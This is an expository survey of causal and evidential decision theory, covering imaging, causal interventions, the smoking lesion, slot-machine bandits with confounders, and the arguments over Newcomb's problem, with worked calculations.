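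In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the million is in the box whatever the agent does, and the other is that the box is empty whatever she does. Her choice is strong evidence about which hypothesis is true, but under Lewis's rule she ignores that evidence and weights the hypotheses by $p$ and $1-p$, as Gibbard and Harper did.

For coins, Lewis used counterfactuals about *chance*. A dependency hypothesis could be a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each option, each specifying the chances that would result if the agent took that option. For the $100 bet, the relevant counterfactual is that if you took it, the chance of heads would be 0.5. Gallow reports that Lewis's main thesis was that one should maximise expected utility over dependency hypotheses, and that he put forward this analysis of them as a subsidiary thesis, "much more tentatively".

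Skyrms was willing to accept Lewis's formulation once he had defined the conditionals himself. He counted "if I were to choose $A$, the chance of $C$ would be $x$" as true when $A$, together with the factors beyond the agent's influence, determines a chance of $x$ for $C$. He and Lewis almost entirely agreed about what anyone should do, but they disagreed about which notion to explain in terms of the other.

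Evidential value involves conditional probability, so $V_{\text{evid}}(A\,\&\,K)$ is undefined when the agent has zero credence in $A\,\&\,K$. If she is certain that the predictor never errs, she gives no credence to taking both boxes and finding the million, so Lewis's formula can't assign a value to two-boxing. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) quotes Lewis's answer that a rational agent is never that certain of anything, because absolute certainty amounts to a resolve never to change one's mind. A tiny credence is enough to make the formula work. This is a sensible standard for real agents, but Lewis also wanted decision theory to advise people on the basis of whatever beliefs they have, and his rule gives no advice to someone who is certain of the predictor.

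### Imaging

J. Howard Sobel and James Joyce worked with whole histories instead of dividing them into dependency hypotheses. In their method, called *imaging*, the agent supposes that she performs an act by moving each history's probability to the nearest history or histories in which she performs it.

A small version of Newcomb's problem has four histories. The agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate.

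| History | Credence | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box | Imaged on two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When she conditions on taking one box, she discards both two-box histories, and the million is there with probability 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. When she images on taking one box, she moves the probability of each two-box history to the nearest one-box history, which has the same contents because they were already in place when she chose. The 0.495 on "two boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", and the 0.005 on "two boxes, full" moves to "one box, full". Each one-box history ends up with probability 0.5, so one-boxing is worth 500,000. Imaging on two boxes works the same way and gives 501,000.

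More formally, let $m_A(h,h')$ be the share of history $h$'s probability that moves to $h'$ when she supposes that she does $A$. The shares from each $h$ sum to 1, and all of them go to histories in which she does $A$. Her probability for $h'$ on the supposition that she does $A$ is

$$P_A(h')=\sum_h P(h)\,m_A(h,h'),$$

and the value of the act is

$$V_{\text{image}}(A)=\sum_{h'} P_A(h')\,U(h').$$

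This is the general formula for expected utility with which the subject began, with $P_A$ now obtained by imaging. In the Newcomb example, every share is 0 or 1. In the coin example, half the probability of a history in which you decline the bet moves to a history in which you bet and the coin lands heads, and half to one in which you bet and it lands tails. The bet is therefore worth −$99.50 again. Sobel took a share of a half to mean that if you took the bet, the coin might, *with a chance of a half*, land heads. Joyce took $P_A(h')$ to be the agent's view of how likely $h'$ would be if she performed $A$.

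Imaging also works when the predictor is infallible. Suppose the agent assigns credence 0.5 to "one box, full", 0.5 to "two boxes, empty" and zero to the other two histories. When she images on two-boxing, the 0.5 on "one box, full" moves to "two boxes, full". She had zero credence in that history, but it still has a utility, so two-boxing again has an expected utility of 501,000.

It is less obvious what to do with a history in which she performs the act anyway. Suppose that in one history she bets on heads and wins. When she images on betting, does this history keep all its probability, or does half of it move to a history in which she bets and loses? Rabinowicz reports that he, Lewis and Sobel discussed this by letter in 1982. Lewis thought half should move, because a coin that in fact lands heads still had a 50 per cent chance of landing tails. Sobel, who had at first left the matter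 open, by then thought the history should keep all its probability. Rabinowicz agreed with Sobel and went further. He thought that if she declines the bet and someone tosses the coin regardless, the actual result should still count towards what would have happened had she bet, as people judge in Morgenbesser's case.

One of his examples shows how little this usually matters. An agent can bet that two coins will land the same way. The first has a 1/2 chance of heads and the second a 1/3 chance. Someone will toss the first coin whatever she does, but nobody will toss the second unless she bets. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. Rabinowicz holds the first coin's result fixed. If it lands heads, she needs heads from the second coin too, so her chance of winning is 1/3. If it lands tails, her chance is 2/3. But she doesn't know how the first coin will land, so she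 still has to average 1/3 and 2/3, which again gives 1/2. The two methods can give different advice if she has advance information about how the coin will land, but Lewis set such cases aside.

### When the formulas agree

| Version | What the agent averages over | What must be determinate |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker; Gibbard and Harper | Outcomes, weighted by credence in counterfactuals | The outcome each act would have |
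| Skyrms; Lewis | States or hypotheses outside her influence, weighted by credence | The chances each act would produce |
| Sobel; Joyce | Histories, weighted by imaged probability | Neither of these |

Gallow collects proofs that these formulas agree on the value of every act under certain conditions. Lewis's rule reduces to Gibbard and Harper's if each act would have a definite outcome, and each outcome consists of an act together with a state and includes everything the agent cares about. A dependency hypothesis can then be a list giving the outcome of each act. The agent's credence that $A$ would lead to $O$ is the total of her credences in the lists that pair $A$ with $O$, so the two rules compute the same sum with the terms grouped differently. For instance, the student can multiply 18 by 0.5 and by 0.4, his credences in the two hypotheses on which studying leads to a pass, and add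 the results, or he can multiply 18 by 0.9, his credence that he would pass if he studied.

The step from Lewis's rule to imaging needs different assumptions. Each act must have definite chances of producing its results, and imaging must divide each history's probability according to those chances. The agent must also set her credences by the chances, as Lewis's *Principal Principle* requires. On this principle, someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.5 and has no special information about the result should have credence 0.5 in heads. The chances that $A$ would produce are the same in every history in which a particular dependency hypothesis $K$ holds, so imaging on $A$ moves the probability of all these histories to those in which she does $A$ and $K$ still holds. The total probability of $K$ therefore remains $P(K)$. Within $K$, the probabilities after imaging equal the chances,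 and by the Principal Principle these equal her credences conditional on $A\,\&\,K$. The average utility within $K$ is therefore $V_{\text{evid}}(A\,\&\,K)$, as in Lewis's formula. In the Newcomb table, for example, "Full" has a total probability of 0.5 both before and after imaging, and only the number of boxes she takes changes.

Skyrms's states may be more detailed than Lewis's hypotheses, but the extra detail doesn't change an act's expected utility. Suppose an agent splits "the million is there" according to whether it is raining in Paris. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 in either case, and her credences in the two cases add up to her credence that the million is there. Gallow proves that this holds generally, provided that both partitions settle the chances and the agent's credences match those chances. Rabinowicz had objected that Sobel's theory requires hypotheses about how everything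 depends on the agent's acts, including things she doesn't care about. Lewis similarly replied that adding those things would not change the value of any act.

Rabinowicz found a gap in this equivalence. Suppose that, under imaging on $A$, histories in which she performs $A$ keep all their probability, and some histories in which she doesn't perform it divide theirs between several others. To turn imaging into Lewis's formula, we have to group together the histories whose probability is divided in the same way. A history that divides its probability can't be in the same group as one in which she does $A$, since the latter keeps all of its probability. She therefore never does $A$ in the first history's group $K$, and $V_{\text{evid}}(A\,\&\,K)$ is undefined. Lewis replied that he did not want histories to keep all their probability. Rabinowicz is right that this doesn't fully answer him,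 because Sobel thought it could be reasonable to let them keep it, and that view would be incoherent if Lewis's formula captured everything in Sobel's theory.

### Choosing the partition

The evidential rule gives an act $A$ the same value, $\sum_Z P(Z\mid A)\,V_{\text{evid}}(A\,\&\,Z)$, for any partition of the possibilities into cells $Z$. The corresponding sum with plain credences $P(Z)$ can vary with the partition, so Skyrms's and Lewis's theories depend on having the right one.

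Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem puts "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" into Lewis's formula in place of dependency hypotheses, with credences 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing then scores 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, so the formula gives the evidential answer even though it is causal in form. The partition is at fault because, once the predictor has made his forecast, whether it is right depends on her choice and is therefore within her influence.

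Lewis pointed out an even worse choice. Suppose a diner cares only about whether her dinner is good, which is worth 10, or bad, which is worth 0. One of the two restaurants in town nearly always serves good food and the other hardly ever does. If she divides the possibilities into "dinner is good" and "dinner is bad" and her credence in a good dinner is 0.6, then going to the better restaurant scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Going to the worse one also scores 6, because a good dinner there is worth 10 as well. The same thing happens whenever the cells sort histories by their utility. Within a cell where every history has utility $u$, every act is worth $u$, and so every act gets the overall score

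$$\sum_u P(\text{utility is } u)\,u.$$

The act no longer appears in the formula at all. An agent who used this partition would be indifferent between any two options whatever.

Sobel and Joyce's approach avoids the problem, because it starts from a sum over individual histories. The agent can still group the histories into cells if that is convenient, but she has to use imaged probabilities for the cells and also within them. For any partition,

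$$V_{\text{image}}(A)=\sum_Z P_A(Z)\,V_A(Z),\qquad V_A(Z)=\sum_h P_A(h\mid Z)\,U(h).$$

Grouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total, so she can now use even the bad partitions. When she supposes that she one-boxes, the predictor is right if the box is full, which has probability 0.5, so one-boxing scores 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000. When she supposes that she two-boxes, he is right if the box is empty, which also has probability 0.5, so two-boxing scores 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000. Similarly, the diner's probability of a good dinner is high when she supposes that she goes to the better restaurant and low when she supposes that she goes to the worse one. She still needs her causal beliefs, but they now determine where each history's probability goes, whereas for Lewis they determine the partition.

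Ellery Eells objected that Skyrms's theory demands a lot of an agent, because to find the right states she must understand what it is for something to lie outside her influence and to be causally relevant. He also complained that the theory had no *representation theorem*, although Jeffrey's evidential theory already had one. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity (if she prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, she prefers $A$ to $C$), then there are probabilities and utilities whose expected utilities match her preferences.

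Armendt supplied a theorem for Skyrms's theory by adapting work by Peter Fishburn. He adds *conditional preferences*, which are preferences on a hypothesis. On the hypothesis that he is in hospital with a serious illness, Armendt strongly prefers to have medical insurance. On the hypothesis that he has insurance, he is much less keen to be in hospital, although the combination of facts is the same. The theorem shows that a rich enough set of such preferences determines a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. Armendt can also state conditions on the agent's preferences sufficient for a partition to be suitable. This is a reasonable answer to Eells, since the theory can then apply to someone with no philosophical account of influence. But the theorem assumes far more preferences than anyone has, including preferences about lotteries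 whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries.

Joyce proved a more general theorem in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the expected utility formula. So causal decision theory has as good a formal foundation as evidential decision theory, and we can't use this kind of foundation to decide which is right.

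### The unborn dentist

Lewis's account of dependency hypotheses requires that each act would produce definite chances. Joyce offers a counterexample, which Gallow quotes, in which you have one more child than you ever actually have. Joyce thinks the objective chance that she would grow up to be a dentist has no definite value, because nothing in the actual facts makes one figure more reasonable than another.

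The same problem arises for a couple deciding tonight whether to try for a baby, though a defender of Lewis might call this supposition more precise and the earlier one too vague. The couple could go ahead in many ways, seconds apart, that would lead to different children with different talents and different chances of becoming a dentist. None of these ways seems to depart less from actual history than the rest. This difficulty made Lewis allow ties between nearest histories, and it remains when we move from outcomes to chances. Hedden similarly thinks that anyone who doubts that each act would have a definite outcome should also doubt that it would always have definite chances.

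Lewis had already admitted to misgivings. He wrote that if his assumption ever had to be given up, his theory and Sobel's would differ and we might have to choose between them, but he put off that choice. Joyce thought the choice had to be made, and sided with Sobel. Imaging doesn't require a history's shares to match counterfactual chances that don't exist. Joyce accepts that the shares match those chances wherever the chances are definite, and elsewhere he only sets limits. The probability of $C$ imaged on $A$ must be at least the agent's expectation of the chance that $C$ would have, and at most 1 minus her expectation of the chance that not-$C$ would have.

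For example, suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that her next child has a definite chance of 0.01 of becoming a dentist, and 20 per cent confident that there is no definite chance. Her expectation is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for "dentist" and 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 for "not a dentist". Her imaged probability for "dentist" may therefore lie anywhere between 0.008 and 1 − 0.792 = 0.208. This range is wide enough that, if the stakes were high, two agents with the same credences about chances could rationally make different choices.

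Gallow describes one way to choose a figure within the limits. The agent considers every history consistent with what would definitely be true if she performed the act, then averages the chances in those histories, weighting each history by her credence in it. A mother who thinks that about one in a hundred children like hers becomes a dentist can use that figure, even if there is no fact about which child she would have had. The drawback is that her imaged probabilities then depend partly on what would happen if she acted and partly on how she spreads her credence over possibilities when no fact determines which of them would be realized.

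## Choice as an intervention in a causal model

An agent who images on an act has to judge, for each history she thinks possible, what the nearest history is in which she performs the act. With a causal model, she can find it by writing down which factors influence which others, setting her act directly, and recalculating everything that depends on it.

### Graphs and equations

Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016) uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals to two executioners, X and Y. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. A *causal graph* of this story has an arrow from each factor to those it directly influences, so arrows run from the order to the signal, the signal to each executioner, and each executioner to the death.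 No path of arrows may lead back to where it started.

The graph shows what influences what, but not how. For that, each factor with an arrow into it needs a *structural equation*. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are:

$$\text{signal}:=\text{order},\quad X:=\text{signal},\quad Y:=\text{signal},\quad \text{death}:=\max(X,Y)$$

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. The order has no equation because its causes lie outside the model. Such variables are *exogenous*, and the rest are *endogenous*.

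Suppose the court gives no order and nobody fires. To find out what would have happened if X had fired, we replace his equation with $X:=1$ and leave the others alone. The court still gives no order, the captain still doesn't signal and Y still doesn't fire, but the prisoner dies. This replacement is an *intervention*, which Pearl writes as $do(X=1)$. Conditioning on X's firing leaves all the equations in place. Under those equations, X fires only on the court's order, so anyone who learns that he fired should conclude that Y fired too.

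Intervening is a form of imaging. The values of the exogenous variables, together with the equations, determine everything else in the model. Intervening on the agent's act moves the probability of each history to the history with the same exogenous values and the new act. A history in which the agent already performs that act keeps all its probability, as Sobel proposed.

Loop-free causal models correspond to a class of nearest-history models, but Rachael Briggs showed in 2012 that the correspondence fails for counterfactuals nested inside other counterfactuals. Suppose that the court does order the execution and both men fire. If we intervene to make X fire, which he does anyway, we remove the equation that makes his firing depend on the captain's signal, so he would fire even if the captain hadn't signalled. It is therefore true that if X had fired, the prisoner would have died even if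 the captain hadn't signalled. X did fire, yet it is false that the prisoner would have died even if the captain hadn't signalled. This is a problem for the logic of counterfactuals, but it hardly affects decision theory, whose formulas use only counterfactuals that aren't nested.

### The smoking lesion calculated

In the smoking lesion case, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and from smoking and cancer to the agent's utility. Suppose half the population has the lesion. People with it smoke with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.2. The probability of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 100.

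When the agent conditions on smoking, her credence in the lesion rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. When she intervenes, she deletes the equation that makes smoking depend on the lesion, so her credence in the lesion stays at 0.5. Her probabilities for cancer are therefore

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid \text{smoke})=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid do(\text{smoke}))=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5.$$

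| | Probability of lesion | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on smoking | 0.8 | 0.74 | 10 − 74 = −64 |
| Condition on abstaining | 0.2 | 0.26 | −26 |
| Intervene to smoke | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Intervene to abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 |

Conditioning favors abstaining by 38 units, and intervening favors smoking by 10. The intervention replaces $P(\text{lesion}\mid\text{act})$ with $P(\text{lesion})$, as Skyrms's rule does, but keeps any real effect of smoking. If smoking itself raised the probability of cancer by more than 10 percentage points, the model would also have an arrow from smoking to cancer, and intervening would favor abstaining.

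### Meek and Glymour's proposal

Meek and Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that evidential and causal decision theorists can both use Jeffrey's formula and disagree only about which event to condition on. They treat the intervention as a separate event, represented in the smoking graph by an extra variable that has an arrow into smoking and no arrows into itself. The evidential theorist conditions on smoking, and the causal theorist conditions on *intervening to smoke*.

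Their argument relies on the *causal Markov condition*, under which a variable is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't influence, given the values of its direct causes. Nothing in the graph influences the intervention, and the intervention doesn't influence the lesion, so they are independent. Conditional on intervening to smoke, the agent's credence in the lesion stays at 0.5, and smoking is the better choice. Similarly, conditional on intervening to take one box in Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million is her present credence that it is there. Meek and Glymour conclude that the dispute is about whether someone who decides is thereby intervening. In a sentence that Stern quotes, they write that it "does not turn on any difference in normative principles".

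Christopher Hitchcock endorsed this understanding of causal decision theory and extended it to decisions involving crystal balls and time travel. He considered only agents who are certain of a single causal model, and the proposal faces a problem when agents are uncertain which model is correct. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* uses two weather forecasters to explain why. The first puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 0.8, and the second puts both at 0.4. They agree that the two events are independent. You are certain that one forecaster is right and think each equally likely to be, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as credible as the second, and your credence in bad air should rise to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. You therefore treat rain and bad air as correlated,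 although you are certain that neither influences the other and that they have no common cause.

The same thing can happen with an intervention and an outcome. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, a blog post, gives an example in which the agent divides her credence equally between two hypotheses. The chance that she intervenes to smoke and the chance that she gets cancer are both 0.9 on one hypothesis and both 0.1 on the other. Her credence in cancer is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 conditional on intervening to smoke, and 0.18 conditional on intervening to abstain. With the utilities above, smoking has an expected utility of −72 and abstaining −18, so she abstains because of a correlation that she knows to be spurious.

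Stern's *interventionist decision theory*, published in 2017, avoids this by weighting each causal model $K$ by the agent's plain credence in it:

$$V_{\text{int}}(A)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_O P(O\mid do(A)\,\&\,K)\,U(O).$$

In the example, smoking scores −80 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, an average of −40, and abstaining scores −90 and −10, an average of −50. The advice is causal again, but the formula is essentially Lewis's, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Evidential theorists don't accept that formula, so Meek and Glymour's reconciliation no longer works. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) also questions whether Meek and Glymour's advice is general enough, since it covers only agents who think they are intervening and agents who think they are not, and an agent might well be unsure.

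In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to recover the reconciliation by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. Under *chance transparency*, the agent must be certain of the chance that she will take each option. Every hypothesis she takes seriously then gives her intervention the same chance, so intervening is no evidence for one hypothesis over another. *Chance indifference* also requires all her options to have equal chances.

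The stronger condition matters when the agent has information about the effects of her choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. An underweight baby has better prospects if the cause is its mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition, so smoking would be good news about the baby's genes, although it can't change them. Smoking and the genetic condition both affect the baby's weight, which she already knows, so the two remain correlated even if she treats smoking as an intervention. She can satisfy chance transparency, since she may be certain of all the chances. But the oracle's news will generally make one option more likely than the other, and by chance indifference she then has no genuine choice.

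Stern doesn't claim to have established chance indifference, and it looks too strong. A parent deciding whether to pull a child out of a pond is almost certain to do it, but it would be strange to say that she therefore isn't choosing.

### Choices that have causes

Newcomb's problem makes it awkward for an agent to think of herself as intervening, because she would have to believe that the predictor can't foresee her choice even though she knows he foresees nearly everyone's. According to Stern, an interventionist can admit this and reply that only interventions are genuine choices and that norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the possibility that she isn't intervening, however probable it is, and choose as if she were.

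The blog post objects that a choice can have causes and still be a choice. Suppose certain factors completely determine how many boxes the agent takes, and the predictor is sometimes wrong only because he can't see those factors clearly. Nothing outside them could set her choice, so no intervention of the required kind is possible. A robot could be in this position, and it would still face a decision. Alternatively, suppose random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they come from outside the graph and are independent of everything the predictor studied. But she doesn't control them, and it would be odd to rate one-boxing by assuming that her muscles had twitched.

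These objections seem right if an intervention is an event on which an agent conditions. But they don't rule out deleting the equation for her act to work out what the act would lead to. We don't have to suppose that X's shots are uncaused to ask what would have happened if he had fired, and Lewis's account of counterfactuals uses small miracles without requiring anyone to believe that miracles happen. Stern himself notes that Pearl's $P(y\mid do(x))$ isn't a true conditional probability and has more in common with imaging. A two-boxer can therefore accept that her choice has causes and that the predictor knows them, and still calculate with $do$. But she can't then say that she and the one-boxer apply the same formula.

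According to the post, she doesn't need $do$ either. She can treat Lewis's two dependency hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty, as separate causal models. Conditioning on the ordinary act within each model then favors two-boxing, as in his formula. This is correct, and it reproduces −40 and −50 for the lesion case if she uses one model for having the lesion and one for lacking it. Deleting the equation is still useful because it lets her leave the lesion as an uncertain variable within one model.

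### Using one's own inclination as evidence

An agent often notices what she is inclined to do before she settles on doing it, and the inclination may tell her something about her situation. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines that can sense whether a gambler is drunk. The casino has found that gamblers drift towards machine 2 if they are drunk and the lights aren't blinking, or sober and the lights are blinking. Otherwise they drift towards machine 1. The gamblers don't know this. All four combinations are equally likely, and the casino sets the probability of winning as follows, with "natural" marking the machine that gamblers choose when left alone:

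| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10% (natural) | 50% | 40% | 20% (natural) |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10% (natural) | 20% (natural) | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. Inspectors send players to machines at random and find that both machines pay out exactly 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary gamblers win only 15 per cent of the time on either machine. These figures give no reason to prefer one machine over the other.

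But a gambler who feels drawn to machine 1 must be in the first or last column of the table. If he follows his inclination he wins 15 per cent of the time, and if he plays machine 2 he wins (50 + 40)/2 = 45 per cent. The same figures hold in reverse for someone drawn to machine 2. Everyone should play the machine they don't feel like playing. Bareinboim and his coauthors' *regret decision criterion* is to choose the act $a$ that maximises

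$$E(Y_a\mid X=x),$$

where $x$ is the act the agent is inclined towards and $Y_a$ is the payoff she would get from $a$.

They simulated 1,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times, with learning algorithms that had to discover the payouts. Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries an option more often when it seems more likely to be the best, ignored inclinations and fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play. A version that recorded the inclination as one more observation fell 11 short, and their own version fell about 1 short. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from taking inclinations into account at all. Their version also started with the known win rates of gamblers who follow their inclinations, but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it had to learn the win rates for going against them by playing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement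 Learning* (2026) extends the criterion to sequences of decisions.

Causal decision theorists can accept the criterion. The inclination comes before the final choice and the agent can observe it, so she should condition on it as she would on any other evidence, and then intervene on the act. In the smoking case, suppose she notices an inclination to smoke and that this inclination is exactly what the old smoking equation produced. Her credence in the lesion rises to 0.8. Smoking is now worth −64 and abstaining −74. If she notices an inclination to abstain, smoking is worth −16 and abstaining −26. She should smoke in both cases. The evidential calculation compared −64 with −26, which are the prospects of two different people, a smoker who follows her inclination and an abstainer who follows hers. (Some evidentialists argue that once an agent has noticed her inclination, their own theory tells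 her to smoke too, an argument known as the tickle defence.)

### Personal decision theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes this attention to the individual as far as it can go. He represents an agent by $\varepsilon$, the complete list of background factors that determine how her variables turn out. Writing $m$ for her own model of the world and $U(a)$ for the utility that act $a$ would produce, he defines each theory by the quantity its followers maximise:

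$$\text{EDT: }E(U\mid A=a;m)\qquad \text{CDT: }E(U(a);m)\qquad \text{PDT: }E(U(a,\varepsilon)\mid\varepsilon;m)$$

The first two are averages over a population. *Personal decision theory* (PDT) concerns what the act would do for this particular agent.

To compare the theories, Sjölander asks which one a policy-maker should instil in everybody, for instance through education. He scores each theory $d$ by $E(U(d))$, the average utility if everyone followed it. He assumes that agents have correct models of whatever quantity their theory uses, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT and any other theory that prescribes the same act for everyone, and that PDT does at least as well as any theory. In his example, each person gets a utility of 1 from one option and 0 from the other. If smoking is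 better for 60 per cent of people, followers of CDT all smoke and average 0.6, while followers of PDT each take the option that is better for them and average 1.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a follower of PDT with a correct model knows exactly what utility each act would give her, and nobody can do better than an agent who knows that and chooses the act with the most utility. In the casino, she would know whether the next play on each machine would pay out, whereas real gamblers' only evidence is their own inclination. Sjölander's CDT is also narrower than the theory Gibbard, Harper and Lewis defended, in which the agent uses her own credences, including anything she has learned about herself. Sjölander suspects that some authors had the individual reading in mind, and that seems right for Lewis's theory.

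In his treatment of Newcomb's problem, $x$ is the small sum and $z$ is the large one. CDT and PDT both prescribe two-boxing, and EDT prescribes one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. The predictor may detect which theory an agent follows, perhaps from her eye movements or brain activity. The theory then affects her winnings through the prediction as well as through her act. This violates the second assumption, so the proof that PDT is best no longer applies.

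Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. People with CDT always gain the extra $x$, but they lose $z$ more often, by $\Delta$. On average they do better by

$$x-z\Delta,$$

so CDT wins if $\Delta<x/z$. If the predictor uses only facts like age and education, which a change of theory leaves alone, $\Delta$ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. If instilling CDT raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.99, people with CDT average $11,000 and people with EDT $990,000. The policy-maker might even do best with a theory that leaves the choice partly to chance, if a small probability of two-boxing hardly affects the forecast (though Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to randomise).

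Sjölander complains that writers on Newcomb's problem declare one theory better without saying what they are measuring, and here his complaint is fair. But a two-boxer can agree with the whole calculation, because her claim is about which boxes to take after the prediction has been made, and the calculation is about which theory a policy-maker should instil beforehand.

### Causal beliefs inferred from preferences

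All these rules assume that the agent has a causal model. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) show how an observer could infer that model from the agent's preferences over interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5 per cent, borrow a million dollars, and otherwise do nothing".

The main idea is to look for indifference. Suppose that, in given economic circumstances, a central banker is indifferent between raising the interest rate alone and raising it while also setting unemployment at 6 per cent by a separate intervention. A natural explanation is that she expects the higher rate to bring unemployment to 6 per cent anyway, so the extra intervention would change nothing.

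Halpern and Piermont put five conditions on an agent's preferences among interventions. One guarantees that the preferences can be represented by probabilities and utilities. The others require that the agent has no doubt about the equations, that any intervention leaves every other variable with some value, that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and that causal influence never runs in a circle. The agent's preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a causal model without loops, with probabilities for its exogenous variables and utilities for complete outcomes, in which the agent always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility.

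The banker's preferences may fit more than one model. She may be indifferent to an extra intervention because she doesn't care whether unemployment is 6 or 7 per cent, and then her preferences fit equations that give either figure. Halpern and Piermont prove that her preferences identify a single model, for every setting of the background variables to which she gives any weight, if and only if there is always exactly one value at which an extra intervention would make no difference to her.

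This theorem improves on Armendt's answer to Eells because it recovers the agent's beliefs about what influences what, while Armendt recovered only the agent's probabilities and utilities and a test for suitable partitions. But it requires the agent to have preferences about interventions that nobody could carry out, such as setting unemployment directly. It also assumes that every option is an intervention, so an evidentialist can accept the theorem and still condition on her own acts.

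## The arguments over Newcomb's problem

An evidentialist can accept everything said about images and interventions and still see no reason to base her choices on them. Two-boxers think they can give her one in Newcomb's problem without appealing to either.

### The case for taking both boxes

Their argument has four premises:

1. When the agent chooses, the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't.
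2. Her choice has no influence on whether it is there.
3. Either way, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and her choice between them doesn't influence the states, she should prefer the first act.

It follows that she should take both boxes.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Gallow gives a version of the problem that makes the argument for taking both boxes hard to resist. An evil genius has given you a sealed cheque, which is yours to keep, and you must decide whether to give her £1,000. She wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted years ago that you would pay, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She is right 60 per cent of the time. By the evidential rule, paying is worth 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 − 1,000 = £599,400, and refusing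 is worth £400,600. But you already have the cheque, and paying won't change its amount. Someone who would refuse to pay but would take only one box in the original problem has to explain the difference.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Wolfgang Spohn challenges the second. He argues that the agent in effect decided before the prediction, since thinking about the problem only reveals the view she already had. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people do reconsider their views and reach quite different conclusions.

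Huw Price and Yang Liu also reject the second premise, but because they favor a theory of causation on which $C$ causes $E$ when it would be rational to bring about $C$ if one wanted only $E$. If taking one box is a good way to get the million, then taking one box causes the million to have been put there, and causal and evidential decision theory agree. The view is coherent, but it can't be used to show that one-boxing is rational, because its causal claim depends on one-boxing being rational.

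The third premise is harder to defend if the predictor never errs. Some one-boxers say the agent is then choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, since the other two outcomes can't occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel replied that certainty about the prediction changes nothing, because an agent who takes one box is sure to get the million but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both.

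Most evidentialists accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. They use dominance only when the states are *probabilistically* independent of the acts, a policy Nozick rejected, whereas two-boxers require only *causal* independence. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* treats this as the fundamental difference between the two theories. The argument for taking two boxes therefore can't persuade evidentialists unless something else supports the fourth premise.

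Andrew Bacon argued for causal decision theory in 2022. He holds that the basic guide to action is the expectation of an act's *actual value*, which is roughly how good things would in fact be if the agent performed it. In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know either act's actual value, but she knows that two-boxing has the higher one by 1,000, so its expected actual value must also be higher by 1,000. Bacon shows that only causal decision theory always maximises this expectation.

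The evidential rule averages the same payoffs, but it uses one set of credences for one-boxing and another for two-boxing. An evidentialist will say that this is right, because the agent should estimate what an act would bring on the assumption that she performs it. Bacon's argument makes the fourth premise more natural, but it assumes that both acts should be rated with the same credences, which the evidentialist denies.

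### Why one-boxers end up richer

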